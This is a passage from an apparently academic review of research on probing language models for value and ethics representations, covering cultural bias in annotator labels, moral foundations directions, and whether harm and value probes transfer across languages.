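TruthfulQA, a widely used set of 817 English questions that Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, avoids this problem by measuring whether a model's answers are true rather than whether the model is lying. Its questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. A model that has absorbed a misconception and repeats it gets a low score, although it isn't lying by the standard definition. Declining to comment counts as truthful, even if the model is concealing the answer. Researchers who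 use the benchmark as a stand-in for honesty are therefore testing for false statements regardless of what the model believes or intends, which is closer to Danziger's account of "tus" than to what most English speakers mean by "lying".

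## An ethics direction built from English-speaking judges

Some researchers look inside a model for a general representation of right and wrong, rather than for one concept such as lying. They often start with ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). Its labels come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, so a direction built from them separates what these people called wrong from what they didn't. In *The discordance between embedded ethics and cultural inference in large language models* (2025), Ramezani and Xu tested whether such a direction predicts how models judge everyday behaviour from 75 countries. It did in most of their models, and norms from low-income countries tended to lie furthest from the direction. It is less clear that the annotators' nationality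 explains this.

### Who labelled ETHICS

ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples in five parts, and Ramezani and Xu used the part on commonsense morality. Hendrycks and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks, to write its short scenarios. Each worker wrote about a narrator who does something clearly wrong, such as suffocating three children, and a narrator who doesn't, such as one who holds a carwash to raise money for a school event. Other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. The longer scenarios come from a Reddit forum whose users vote on whether the person posting was in the wrong. The researchers kept a post only if it had at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement.

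For another part of the dataset, workers ranked experiences by how pleasant a typical person from the United States would find them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes a larger collection that includes ETHICS, and says AI ethics research must address its "demographic imprint".

The filtering removes most cases that English speakers disagree about, and apparently many on which they would disagree with people from other cultures. Annotators from India matched 93.9% of the labels in the commonsense test. Hendrycks and colleagues took the other 6.1% as a sign of some disagreement between cultures, though careless answers may explain some of these mismatches. If Indian annotators had labelled all the same scenarios, the resulting direction would probably have been very similar.

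The workers' background may have had more effect on which scenarios they wrote. Students in Shanghai most often gave littering and spitting as examples of immorality. A dataset that began with scenarios from Shanghai might have contained many more such cases, and a direction built from it might have depended more on manners.

### From labels to a direction

Ramezani and Xu trained their probes on 6,658 commonsense scenarios and kept another 1,705 for testing. They used six open models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families, each in both a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruction-tuned version, trained further to follow instructions.

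At each layer, they took the activation at the last token of every scenario and trained a logistic regression, a probe that turns an activation into a probability:

p = σ(θ · a + b)

Here a is the activation, θ is the list of weights that forms the ethics direction, b is a constant, and the function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A high p marks a scenario as acceptable. Ramezani and Xu also tried the simpler difference of means, but it separated the test scenarios less well in every model.

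The best probe, in the instruction-tuned LLaMA-3.1 8B, classified 82.3% of the test scenarios correctly, compared with about 51% for always guessing the more common label. It misclassified the other 17.7% even though Hendrycks and colleagues had selected the scenarios for being clear-cut.

### One norm from Lebanon

The everyday norms came from the NORMAD dataset. Ramezani and Xu used 1,818 of its short stories, each about someone following or breaking a social norm. In one story, Emily visits her friend Nadia and presents a bouquet with both hands. This is acceptable in Lebanon, so the correct answer is yes.

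The model reads the story, the question of whether Emily's behaviour was socially acceptable, and an instruction to answer only yes or no. Ramezani and Xu then take two measurements. One is the cosine similarity between the ethics direction and the activation at the last token of the prompt, which they call alignment. The other is how strongly the model leans towards the wrong answer:

rejection score = log(probability of "no" / probability of "yes")

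If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" a probability of 0.3, the score is log(0.6/0.3) = log 2, or about 0.69. If the two probabilities were swapped, it would be −0.69. For the 875 stories in which the behaviour is unacceptable, the researchers instead divide the probability of "yes" by that of "no", so a high score means mistaken approval.

If models judge manners by the standard in the ethics direction, they should give high rejection scores to acceptable norms that have low alignment with that direction, and should tend to approve unacceptable behaviour that has high alignment with it.

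Emily's story doesn't mention Lebanon, because NORMAD leaves the countries implicit so that a model can't simply look up the culture. A model that answers "no" may therefore represent Lebanese manners correctly but apply some other standard. In another story, Sam says a quick "Hi" to an acquaintance in a park and walks on. The correct answer is that this is unacceptable, but readers in many countries would see nothing wrong with it. The test is better for finding out which standard a model uses when nobody specifies one than for showing that the model has made a mistake.

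### Which norms the models rejected

In the instruction-tuned LLaMA-2 13B, the correlation between alignment and rejection across the 943 acceptable norms was −0.545, so alignment accounts for about 30% of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards "no". The pattern was similar for unacceptable behaviour, with a correlation of 0.588 between alignment and mistaken approval. The table gives the correlations for acceptable norms in all twelve models and the accuracy of each model's probe on the ETHICS test scenarios.

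| Model | Probe accuracy, base | Probe accuracy, tuned | Correlation, base | Correlation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.668 | 0.710 | −0.295 | −0.286 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.799 | 0.806 | −0.302 | −0.545 |
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.809 | 0.823 | −0.397 | −0.635 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.774 | 0.784 | −0.498 | −0.696 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.599 | 0.617 | −0.095 | 0.024 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.623 | 0.682 | 0.045 | −0.274 |

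Ramezani and Xu also pooled the models in one regression that allowed for differences between them. The coefficient for alignment was −0.444, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.471 to −0.417. This interval is probably too narrow, because the 11,314 data points came from 943 norms, each repeated across about twelve models.

The correlation is stronger after instruction tuning in four of the six models. Ramezani and Xu suggest that the tuning strengthened the models' representation of ethical principles and made them judge norms more rigidly. That is plausible, but one of their own measures is evidence against it for LLaMA-2 13B. The gap in alignment between the acceptable norms the model accepted and those it rejected fell from 2.26 standard deviations to 1.09 after tuning. Base models may also answer yes-or-no questions less consistently, which would weaken any correlation with their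 answers.

The main exceptions are three of the four Gemma-2 models, which show almost no relation between alignment and rejection. Their probes were also poor, at 60% to 68% accuracy, so the researchers may not have found a good ethics direction in these models. Gemma-2 can apparently tell right from wrong, since the tuned 9B model's morality ratings of 68 sentences correlated at 0.91 with people's in *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026). Ramezani and Xu got a better probe from that model (80%) when they replaced ETHICS with a smaller set of moral vignettes. The correlation was still only −0.172 for acceptable norms, but it was 0.441 for unacceptable behaviour. The exceptions therefore seem more likely to reflect poor measurement than a difference in how Gemma-2 judges manners.

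Ramezani and Xu compared regions by sorting the acceptable norms into the World Bank's categories. Alignment was highest for norms from North America and from Europe and Central Asia, and lowest for those from South Asia, Latin America and Sub-Saharan Africa. It was also highest for high-income countries and lowest for low-income countries.

One would expect this pattern if the ethics direction were Western, but the regional groups are rough. The World Bank treats Europe and Central Asia as one region, so the comparison hides any difference between them. NORMAD includes only two countries from North America, six from South Asia and seven from Latin America. The regression also allowed for differences between models but not between topics. If the stories from one region dealt more often with awkward situations, such as refusing food, their alignment might be lower for that reason.

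### Whether the direction carries approval in general

To test for cause and effect, Ramezani and Xu steered the models by adding the ethics direction to the activation of the last token. Steering in the middle layers improved LLaMA-2 13B's F1 score on the norms. It made the model less likely to reject acceptable norms but more likely to approve of unacceptable behaviour.

The rise in F1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because of how the score works:

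F1 = 2C / (2C + A + R)

C is the number of acceptable norms the model accepts, A is the number of unacceptable acts it accepts, and R is the number of acceptable norms it rejects. The score does not count correct rejections of unacceptable acts. Suppose a model accepts 643 of the 943 acceptable norms and 200 of the 875 unacceptable acts. Its F1 is 1286 / 1786, or 0.72. If steering makes it accept another 100 of each, its F1 rises to 1486 / 1986, or 0.75, although the number of correct answers stays the same.

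A model that always said yes would have an F1 score of 0.683. Without steering, the two versions of LLaMA-2 7B score 0.466 and 0.559. Ramezani and Xu report that steering improved this model's F1 by 20%, but an increase of that size would leave either version below 0.683. Steering could therefore have produced the improvement just by making the model say yes more often. If the models had become better at recognising other cultures' norms, they should have wrongly said yes less often and wrongly said no less often.

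Alignment with the ethics direction may partly measure whether the model is about to answer "yes", because Ramezani and Xu take the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They also trained a second kind of direction to make the model answer "right" instead of "wrong" about ETHICS scenarios. In the three models they tried, its correlations with rejection were −0.248, −0.637 and −0.712, close to those of the original direction. A direction that promotes approving answers should predict approving answers, whoever labelled the training examples.

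*A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (2025) makes this interpretation more plausible. It reports that models use largely the same axis to judge whether a word is positive and whether a statement is true. Hendrycks and colleagues had already described their commonsense task as a difficult variation of sentiment prediction, in which a model predicts whether people would react well or badly to a scenario.

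Cho and colleagues provide more direct evidence about how models mix moral approval with other kinds of approval. They wrote sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently, such as a correct and a garbled version of a sentence about donating a kidney. People's ratings of the two were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.33 in the tuned Gemma-2 9B and 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, the Qwen model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water in villages.

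Immoral content lowered the grammar ratings, but bad grammar barely affected the moral ratings. At the layer of the Qwen model where morality and grammar were most entangled, a sentence's position along the moral direction depended on its morality, not its grammar. The moral direction therefore isn't just a measure of how good a sentence is overall. But if moral approval can distort a model's judgement of grammar, it could easily distort its judgement of table manners too, which is close to what Ramezani and Xu believe.

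A control experiment could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could build a direction from praise and criticism with no moral content, such as restaurant reviews, and steer the model with it. If this changed the answers about Emily and Sam just as much, there would be little reason to call the effect ethical.

Ramezani and Xu's second test avoids some of these problems. It uses 1,227 multiple-choice questions from CulturalBench, which name the country. One question asks whether people in Polish culture smile a lot when they meet. The model answered that they smile warmly and maintain eye contact, but the correct answer is that they nod politely and avoid prolonged eye contact. When the tuned LLaMA-2 13B got a question wrong, its answer was on average about half a standard deviation closer to the ethics direction than the correct answer was. Seven of the other eleven models also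 showed a clear difference of this kind, but it was smaller, between 0.13 and 0.34 standard deviations.

The models chose between A, B, C and D, so a tendency to say yes can't explain these results. A preference for pleasant descriptions could explain them, since a warm smile sounds nicer than avoiding someone's eyes. A model with that preference would still do worse on cultures whose good manners sound cold in English.

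### Unfamiliar norms and the missing comparison

Models may also reject norms because those norms rarely appear in their training text. Most of that text is in English and probably describes American dinners far more often than Malian ones. Ramezani and Xu acknowledge this explanation and propose comparing norms that appear more and less often in the training data. If alignment still predicted rejection among equally common norms, rarity couldn't fully explain it.

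Cho and colleagues ran a similar check in their study of grammar. They controlled for perplexity, which is high when a model assigns a text low probability. Qwen2.5 7B's moral and grammatical ratings remained correlated, and the correlation was still 0.40 in a set of sentences with matched perplexity. Rarity is therefore unlikely to explain that effect, but a sentence with unusual grammar is rare in a different way from a sentence about an unusual custom.

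All of Ramezani and Xu's prompts were in English, so their results don't show whether a model would judge a Lebanese custom differently in Arabic. They also use countries as stand-ins for cultures, though they recognise that people within a country can have different values. Some of the norms in their datasets may be inaccurate.

The best test of the annotators' influence would be to build an ethics direction from another community's judgements, which has not yet been done. Ramezani and Xu repeated their analysis with a direction built from moral vignettes and found the same pattern, but those vignettes also came from English-speaking countries. They suggest using other communities' judgements in future, but note that few datasets exist in other languages. If a direction built from Indian or Japanese examples also put North American norms first, the Western tilt would have to come from the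 models or the stories instead of the annotators. The high agreement of the Indian annotators makes that a real possibility.

Researchers could begin in Japan. *JETHICS* (2025) describes a Japanese dataset of ethical judgements, but warns that the data may only partially reflect Japanese morality. A fair comparison would need to use the same models and norms throughout. Researchers would build one direction from translated ETHICS scenarios with Japanese labels, and another from scenarios that Japanese people wrote. The first would show the effect of the labels, and the second would add the effect of choosing the scenarios.

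### Moral foundations inside models

A single ethics direction treats morality as one scale. Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jesse Graham helped develop, divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, and some versions add liberty. The theory calls care and fairness "individualizing" foundations because they protect individuals, and loyalty, authority and sanctity "binding" foundations because they hold groups together. Two studies from 2026 looked for these foundations inside language models.

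Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, conclude that models represent and distinguish moral foundations in line with human judgements. They studied both the base and tuned versions of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They built a direction for each foundation from the difference in means between short vignettes about it, such as a person mocking a stranger, and vignettes about violations of ordinary social norms. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled as being about a foundation lay further along its direction than posts labelled non-moral.

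The separation appeared for all five foundations in all seven base models, but it was modest. The median model's AUC ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers reported results from the layer that best separated these same posts.

The relations between the foundations didn't match the theory. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14, and sanctity was distinct from the others in 12. Yu and colleagues point out that the theory's two groups aren't stable across human cultures either. That is a fair defence of the models, and it also means there is no single human pattern for them to match.

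The "human judgements" in this study came from a small number of people, with help from a model. GPT-5-mini wrote about nine in ten of the 1,325 vignettes, guided by an existing English set, and experts reviewed them. In addition, 39 participants, mainly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated how wrong the behaviour was in a sample of vignettes. The old and new vignettes received similar ratings, 3.45 and 3.31 out of 5. This shows that the new ones were about as serious, but it doesn't show that people would assign them to the same foundations.

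The Reddit labels are a more independent source of human judgement. But the posts were in English, and Yu and colleagues kept only those with a single foundation and high-confidence labels. As with ETHICS, this left out the cases annotators were most likely to disagree on. The strongest separation was in a base model from the Chinese Qwen family, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it on Chinese text, and they acknowledge that they don't know how their results would carry over to other languages.

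Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, is more cautious about the match with human psychology. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each of six foundations on three OLMo models. Each probe had only 32 training examples, written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and each example paired a moral sentence with a neutral one on the same topic.

The six directions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.26 in the smallest model, compared with 0.013 for six directions representing non-moral contrasts such as tense and topic. The moral directions were thus distinct but overlapped somewhat. Reblitz-Richardson found no evidence that they fell into individualizing and binding groups. The test was weak because six foundations can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have had a one in ten probability of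 arising by chance. Care and sanctity were the most consistent pair, whereas Yu and colleagues usually found sanctity to be the most isolated foundation.

Yu and colleagues argue that separate directions are evidence for several moral foundations, and against the theory that all moral judgement rests on perceived harm. Reblitz-Richardson's directions share a common component, which complicates this argument because a defender of the harm theory could say that the component represents perceived harm. It might also represent emotional intensity, since moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson mentions this possibility and describes a control for it, but didn't run the control.

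Reblitz-Richardson also compared directions built from different authors' examples. In the 7B model, directions built from published, human-rated vignettes had cosine similarities of only 0.07 to 0.21 with directions for the same foundations built from Claude's sentences. The angles between them were therefore 78 to 86 degrees, much wider than the 45 degrees between communities A and B. Reblitz-Richardson takes the positive values as evidence that both sets of examples pick out something real in the model, and they are higher than expected for random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions. But they are so low that the two "care" directions could easily classify a new text differently.

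Part of the difference is probably noise, because the comparison used only five published vignettes per foundation. Researchers could estimate the noise by drawing several sets of five from Claude's sentences and comparing the directions they produce. If those directions agreed much better with one another than with the directions from the human vignettes, the choice of author would be affecting the result. This matters more as models replace people in this work. For *BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o wrote the training texts for ten human values and scored every token in them for relevance.

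## What is shown when one value direction works in many languages

A direction built from examples in one language sometimes also sorts texts in another, which researchers call cross-lingual transfer. For example, the lie detector trained on English answers about capital cities also worked in four other languages. If a harm direction built from English texts also works in Chinese and Swahili, a developer may conclude that speakers of all three languages share a concept of harm and that one check will serve them all. Most transfer experiments can't support that conclusion, because they use machine translations of English texts and keep the original labels. They show how a model handles the translations, but not whether Chinese or Swahili speakers would label them the same way.

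### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

Until 2024, most research on concept directions used only English. Xu and colleagues then looked for seven value concepts in sixteen languages: commonsense morality, deontology (whether a duty or an excuse is reasonable), utilitarianism (which of two experiences is more pleasant), fairness, truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness.

The study compared three families of models trained on different mixtures of languages. About 90% of LLaMA2's training text was English, and no other language in the study made up more than 0.2%. BLOOMZ had a more even mixture, with 30% English, 16% Chinese and 13% French. Qwen's developers published no exact percentages, but its training text was mostly English and Chinese.

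Xu and colleagues built directions for each concept and language from four fifths of the text pairs and tested them on the rest. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly. Averaged over the seven concepts, even the smallest models ordered more than 65% of the pairs correctly in every language in their training data. The 7B version of BLOOMZ exceeded 81% in ten of its twelve languages.

Accuracy on individual concepts varied much more than these averages suggest. In English, LLaMA2-chat 7B ordered every harmfulness pair correctly, but only 78.3% of the fairness pairs. Chichewa, a language of southern Africa, made up 0.00007% of the smallest BLOOMZ model's training text, and that model's utilitarianism direction for Chichewa scored 55.4%, hardly better than guessing.

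The directions for one concept were often very similar across languages. In the three 7B models, English and French directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.95. For different concepts, the average was between 0.44 and 0.54, which is still far above zero, so directions for different values also overlap. One possible reason is that the positive text in most pairs is the nicer one, which could give every direction a component of general approval.

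The directions for different languages were most similar in the middle layers, and their similarity depended on the training data. In LLaMA2-chat 7B, the English directions differed from those of the other languages, which resembled one another. In BLOOMZ, the four languages with the least training text (Tamil, Telugu, Swahili and Chichewa) had the directions least similar to the rest. After allowing for the amount of training text, Xu and colleagues found that related languages had more similar directions. In LLaMA2-chat 7B, similarity correlated at 0.77 with how closely two languages are related, but only at 0.21 with how close they are geographically. Since every language had translations of the same English texts, these correlations probably reflect how the model processes related languages, not how similar their speakers' values are.

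### Sorting one language's texts with another's direction

To test transfer, Xu and colleagues used the direction from one language to order pairs of texts in another. They counted a success only if it did at least as well as the second language's own direction. For deontology, LLaMA2-chat 7B's French direction ordered 90.2% of the French pairs correctly, so the English direction had to reach at least 90.2% on those pairs. A score of 89% would have counted as a failure, even though the English direction would have ordered most of the pairs correctly.

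In LLaMA2 and Qwen, value directions transferred mainly from the dominant languages to those with less training text. Xu and colleagues compared eight languages that LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ share. On English texts, the directions from all seven other languages matched the English direction in BLOOMZ 7B, but none did in LLaMA2-chat 7B. One-way transfer therefore seems to result from an unbalanced mix of languages in the training text, although BLOOMZ also showed some of it for the languages with the least text.

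The success criterion also favours one-way transfer, because a language whose own direction is poor is easier to match. Xu and colleagues found that transfer succeeded more often, though not always, when the direction came from the language with the better accuracy. In LLaMA2-chat 7B, directions from the more accurate language transferred in 55% of cases, compared with 6% for those from the less accurate one. In BLOOMZ, the figures were 68% and 33%.

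### Translated texts with English labels

The French texts in this study were translations that kept their English labels, so the French direction doesn't represent a concept that French speakers supplied. When the English direction sorts French texts as well as the French direction does, the match is between two directions built from the same English labels.

One of the utilitarianism pairs contrasts getting free milkshakes with buying a giant cream cheese shake. According to the English label, the free milkshakes are more pleasant. Readers elsewhere may prefer the cream cheese shake, but the label stays the same in all sixteen languages.

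Xu and colleagues, who set cultural differences aside, argue that translation errors have little effect on their conclusions because similar noise in every language should leave the overall patterns intact. This is a reasonable defence against clumsy translations, but it doesn't address accurate translations whose labels readers in the new language would reject. They also suggest that when an English direction makes errors in another language, those errors might reveal differences in values. But if the labels are English, an error shows only that the direction didn't match the English label, which speakers of the other language might have agreed with.

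Suppose community A labels 100 texts as harmful or harmless, and a developer translates the texts into community B's language. Speakers in B read the translations and reject 30 of the labels. A probe that reproduces A's labels 95% of the time, regardless of the item, still scores 95% on the translated test because the test uses A's labels.

Against B's own judgements, the probe gets 95% of the 70 accepted labels right, which is 66.5 texts. On the 30 rejected labels, it is right only when it fails to reproduce A's label, which happens for 5% of them, or 1.5 texts. The total is 68%. In general:

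score against B = r(1 − d) + (1 − r)d

Here r is how often the probe reproduces A's labels, and d is the share of A's labels that B rejects. A probe that reproduced all of A's labels would score only 70% by B's standard. If the probe's five errors weren't spread evenly, its score could be anywhere from 65%, if all five were on labels B accepts, to 75%, if all five were on labels B rejects.

The translated test can also favour the wrong probe. Suppose the developer trains another probe on B's judgements and it reproduces 95% of them. By the same arithmetic, it scores 68% on the translated test. A developer with only that test would discard this probe, even though it matches B's judgements better.

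The figure of 30 in 100 is invented, but real figures can be similar. For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) collected 300 memes with English captions and translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin, and native speakers corrected the translations. At least five people in each of five countries then judged every meme in their own language, and the majority in each country decided whether it counted as hate speech there. The American and Indian labels matched on 67% of the memes. A probe that matched the American labels 95% of the time would match about 65% of the Indian ones.

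Part of that fall would come from disagreement that any two groups of annotators would have. When Bui and colleagues formed random groups of annotators from all five countries, two such groups agreed on 79% of the memes on average. At that rate, the same probe would score about 76%. So roughly 19 of the 30 points it loses come from ordinary disagreement, and 11 come from comparing Americans with Indians. The 11 may be too low, because differences between countries also cause some of the disagreement between the mixed groups.

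The researchers chose memes on divisive topics such as religion, nationality and policing. For requests about breakfasts and bombs, speakers of B might reject almost none of A's labels, which would make the translated test nearly as good as one with new labels. But developers can't know this without asking speakers of B. The majority labels of Western and Beijing students for "immoral" differed on 10 of 26 acts.

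### Moral content after machine translation

The best evidence that labels stay usable after translation comes from *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), which studied one language pair, English and Polish. It used 51,744 Reddit and Twitter posts that trained annotators had already labeled for the moral foundations they expressed. Claude Sonnet translated all of them into Polish for about $200.

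Skórski compared the posts with their translations using LaBSE, a separate model that turns sentences in many languages into comparable lists of numbers. Cosine similarity between a post and its translation averaged 0.889, compared with about 0.30 for random pairs. Centered kernel alignment, which is 1 when the posts have exactly the same pattern of similarities to one another in both languages, was 0.860.

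In the most direct test, Skórski trained simple classifiers to detect each foundation from LaBSE's embeddings, separately for the English and Polish posts. The table gives their AUC.

| Foundation | Reddit, English | Reddit, Polish | Twitter, English | Twitter, Polish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.850 | 0.843 | 0.845 | 0.835 |
| Fairness | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.843 | 0.830 |
| Loyalty | 0.785 | 0.775 | 0.806 | 0.792 |
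| Authority | 0.801 | 0.785 | 0.837 | 0.818 |
| Sanctity | 0.766 | 0.765 | 0.813 | 0.802 |

The losses are small. When Skórski split the posts into ten collections by topic, the median loss was 0.018 and the largest was 0.047, for authority in tweets about All Lives Matter. These results are good evidence that the translations keep most of the cues the English annotators responded to, and that researchers can train a usable Polish classifier without relabelling everything.

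But Skórski didn't collect any judgements from Polish speakers. The labels came from the English posts, and Skórski acknowledges that this makes it impossible to measure whether Poles would label the posts differently. By the arithmetic above, the Polish classifiers could do just as well on this test even if Polish readers rejected a third of the labels.

Skórski attributes the larger losses for authority to a real cultural difference in how Polish speakers express it. The data can't establish this, because Claude wrote all the Polish text. The losses could equally come from poor translations or from LaBSE handling Polish less well.

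The annotators also marked what each post was about, not whether anyone in it had acted wrongly. Two people who disagree about whether children should obey their parents can still agree that a post concerns authority. Labels for right and wrong may therefore carry over to other languages less well than these topic labels.

Translation can also change the act that readers judge. In one post, the writer asks whether it was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple. Claude translated "sleeping with" as a much cruder Polish verb. If Polish readers judged the writer more harshly than Americans did, the verb might be the reason.

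*Myanmar XNLI* (2025) offers a way to separate such effects, though its task is unrelated to morality. Annotators judge how two sentences are related, such as whether one follows from or contradicts the other. Two people who knew both English and Burmese relabeled 100 examples in each language. Their labels matched the original ones 71.25% of the time in English and 63.25% in Burmese. Because their labels often differed from the originals in English too, translation seems to account for only about 8 of the roughly 37 percentage points of disagreement in Burmese.

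A similar study of moral labels would need more annotators. Bilingual people would label both versions of Skórski's posts to show what the translation changed. People in Poland would label the Polish version, and new English speakers would relabel the originals. If the annotators in Poland disagreed with the original labels much more than the new English speakers did, and translation explained only part of the gap, the rest would be a difference between the communities.

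### Shared encoding, shared extension and shared concept

If a value direction found in one language also works in another, that might support any of three claims, each of which needs different data. Shared encoding means that the model represents the value concept in much the same way in both languages. Shared extension means that speakers of the two languages apply their words for the value to the same cases. Shared concept means that they mean the same thing by those words, even if they disagree about some cases.

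Shared encoding is a claim about the model, so researchers can test it with translated texts and inherited labels. Xu and colleagues support it, especially by comparing how well the same concept matches across languages with how well different concepts match. Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, adds evidence from four other open models, though not specifically about values. Schut translated the models' activations at each layer into the word they most resembled. When Llama 3.1 70B continued a French sentence about a boat, its activations resembled the English words "water", "lake" and "sun" before it wrote "eau", "lac" and "soleil". This mostly didn't happen with small grammatical words. Steering towards a word's meaning also worked better with directions built from English than from the language the model was writing in.

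Schut's results suggest that transfer can succeed because the model processes French using concepts it learned mainly from English. An English harm direction would then work well on French texts whether or not French speakers shared that concept of harm.

A test of shared encoding also needs texts that are hard to tell apart by superficial features. The harmfulness pairs that Xu and colleagues used were easy to tell apart. One pair contrasts a question about customer segments with a request for a script that attacks software. In Chichewa, a language missing from its listed training data, LLaMA2-chat 7B ordered 94.2% of the harmfulness pairs correctly, but only 58.1% of the pairs for commonsense morality. For harmfulness, it probably relied on simple cues that survive translation.

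In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured how much such cues matter. They trained harm probes on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. In the easy condition, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions from an unrelated dataset, and prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688. In the hard condition, the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in wording, as a question about killing a frozen computer program resembles one about killing a person. The table gives results for Qwen2.5 7B in eight of the languages. The last column shows translation quality, measured by translating the hard prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals (100 is a perfect match).

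| Language | AUC, easy | AUC, hard | Back-translation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 72.8 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 67.6 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 62.4 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 | 67.7 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 72.0 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 68.6 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 61.9 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 55.5 |

The English probe seems to work in every language when the prompts are easy. When they are hard, it still works well in languages with plenty of training text but performs close to chance in Amharic. The results for Aya Expanse, a model from another family, were similar. Balani and Panda use these results to dispute *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026), which found that models' activations still separated harmful from harmless requests in 23 languages, with an AUC above 0.85 in most. They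 point out that its harmless requests were the easy kind.

To support a claim of shared extension, researchers need fresh judgements from native speakers of each language, which Bui and colleagues collected. They also need examples that originated in each language. All of their 300 memes originally had English captions, so the collection leaves out anything Mandarin speakers would find hateful that had not appeared on an English-language meme site.

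*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 13 models, not their activations, with moral judgements made by native speakers of six languages. The models' average F1 score was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translated labels could not have shown how far the models are from Hindi speakers' judgements. But we can't tell from these scores whether the models apply an English standard to Hindi dilemmas or just read Hindi badly. On another dataset, with Chinese dilemmas and Chinese annotators, the models did slightly better when the dilemmas were presented in Russian than in any other language tested, which is hard to explain if the models hold a different standard for each language.

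To show that people share a concept, researchers need to know their reasons and how they respond to new facts and cases. One meme in the collection has the caption "just in time for new year in cologne", and only the German annotators labelled it hate speech. About 1,200 people had filed criminal complaints after New Year's Eve 2015 in Cologne, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute over refugees. Annotators elsewhere may never have heard of this. If they changed their labels once someone explained it, they and the Germans would probably have the same concept of hate speech and would have disagreed only about the facts. Every annotator had received the same definition, which makes a shared concept more likely.

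Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States to explain why the two countries' labels differed. The researchers classified 5.2% of the explanations as language errors and 84.6% as cultural differences, such as differing social norms or stereotypes that exist in only one country. However, the seven people were explaining other people's labels, and nobody asked the original annotators whether they would accept the explanations.

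### Scarce text or a different concept

Poor transfer is weak evidence that two communities have different concepts, because a model trained on little text in a language may represent almost everything in that language poorly. Xu and colleagues' results for LLaMA2 and BLOOMZ offer a useful comparison. LLaMA2's listed training data contained Korean, Finnish and Hungarian but not Tamil, Telugu or Swahili, and the reverse was true for BLOOMZ. The table gives each model's accuracy on commonsense morality when the directions were built from the same language as the test texts.

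| Language | LLaMA2-chat 7B | BLOOMZ 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 80.3% | 63.4% |
| Finnish | 73.7% | 56.5% |
| Hungarian | 76.4% | 57.5% |
| Tamil | 58.5% | 82.6% |
| Telugu | 57.2% | 82.3% |
| Swahili | 60.8% | 73.9% |

Both models received the same translations with the same labels. If bad translations or Tamil speakers' concept of morality explained LLaMA2's 58.5% on Tamil, BLOOMZ should have scored poorly too. The obvious explanation is that BLOOMZ had learned Tamil and LLaMA2 hadn't.

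Training text probably explains much of what Balani and Panda found as well. Translation quality alone doesn't explain it, since Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal back-translation scores, but the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. Cultural distance from English speakers also seems an unlikely explanation, because the probe did well in Mandarin and Arabic. Unfamiliar wording seems to matter little. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of four African languages correct literal translations and also rewrite them in locally natural terms. In most of the models, the English harm direction had little in common with the directions from either version.

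The way models split words may also contribute. Qwen2.5 needed about 8 tokens in Telugu for each word of the English prompt, but only about 1 in Mandarin. Languages that needed more tokens tended to have larger losses, but Hindi needed about as many tokens as Amharic and lost far less. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of splitting words from that of having little training text.

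The probes were trained only on English, so the experiment can't show whether Qwen2.5 has learned some other distinction between harmful and harmless in Amharic. To find out, researchers could ask Amharic speakers to write and label their own examples, train a new probe on some of them, and test both probes on the rest. If both scored near 0.56, the model would have little usable information about harm in Amharic by either standard. If the new probe reached 0.9 while the English one stayed near 0.56, the model would have learned a distinction that Amharic speakers make and the English probe misses. Researchers would then have a reason to ask the speakers whether they differ from English speakers about the facts, the threshold for harm or the concept of harm.

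## Knowing a community's norms and judging by them
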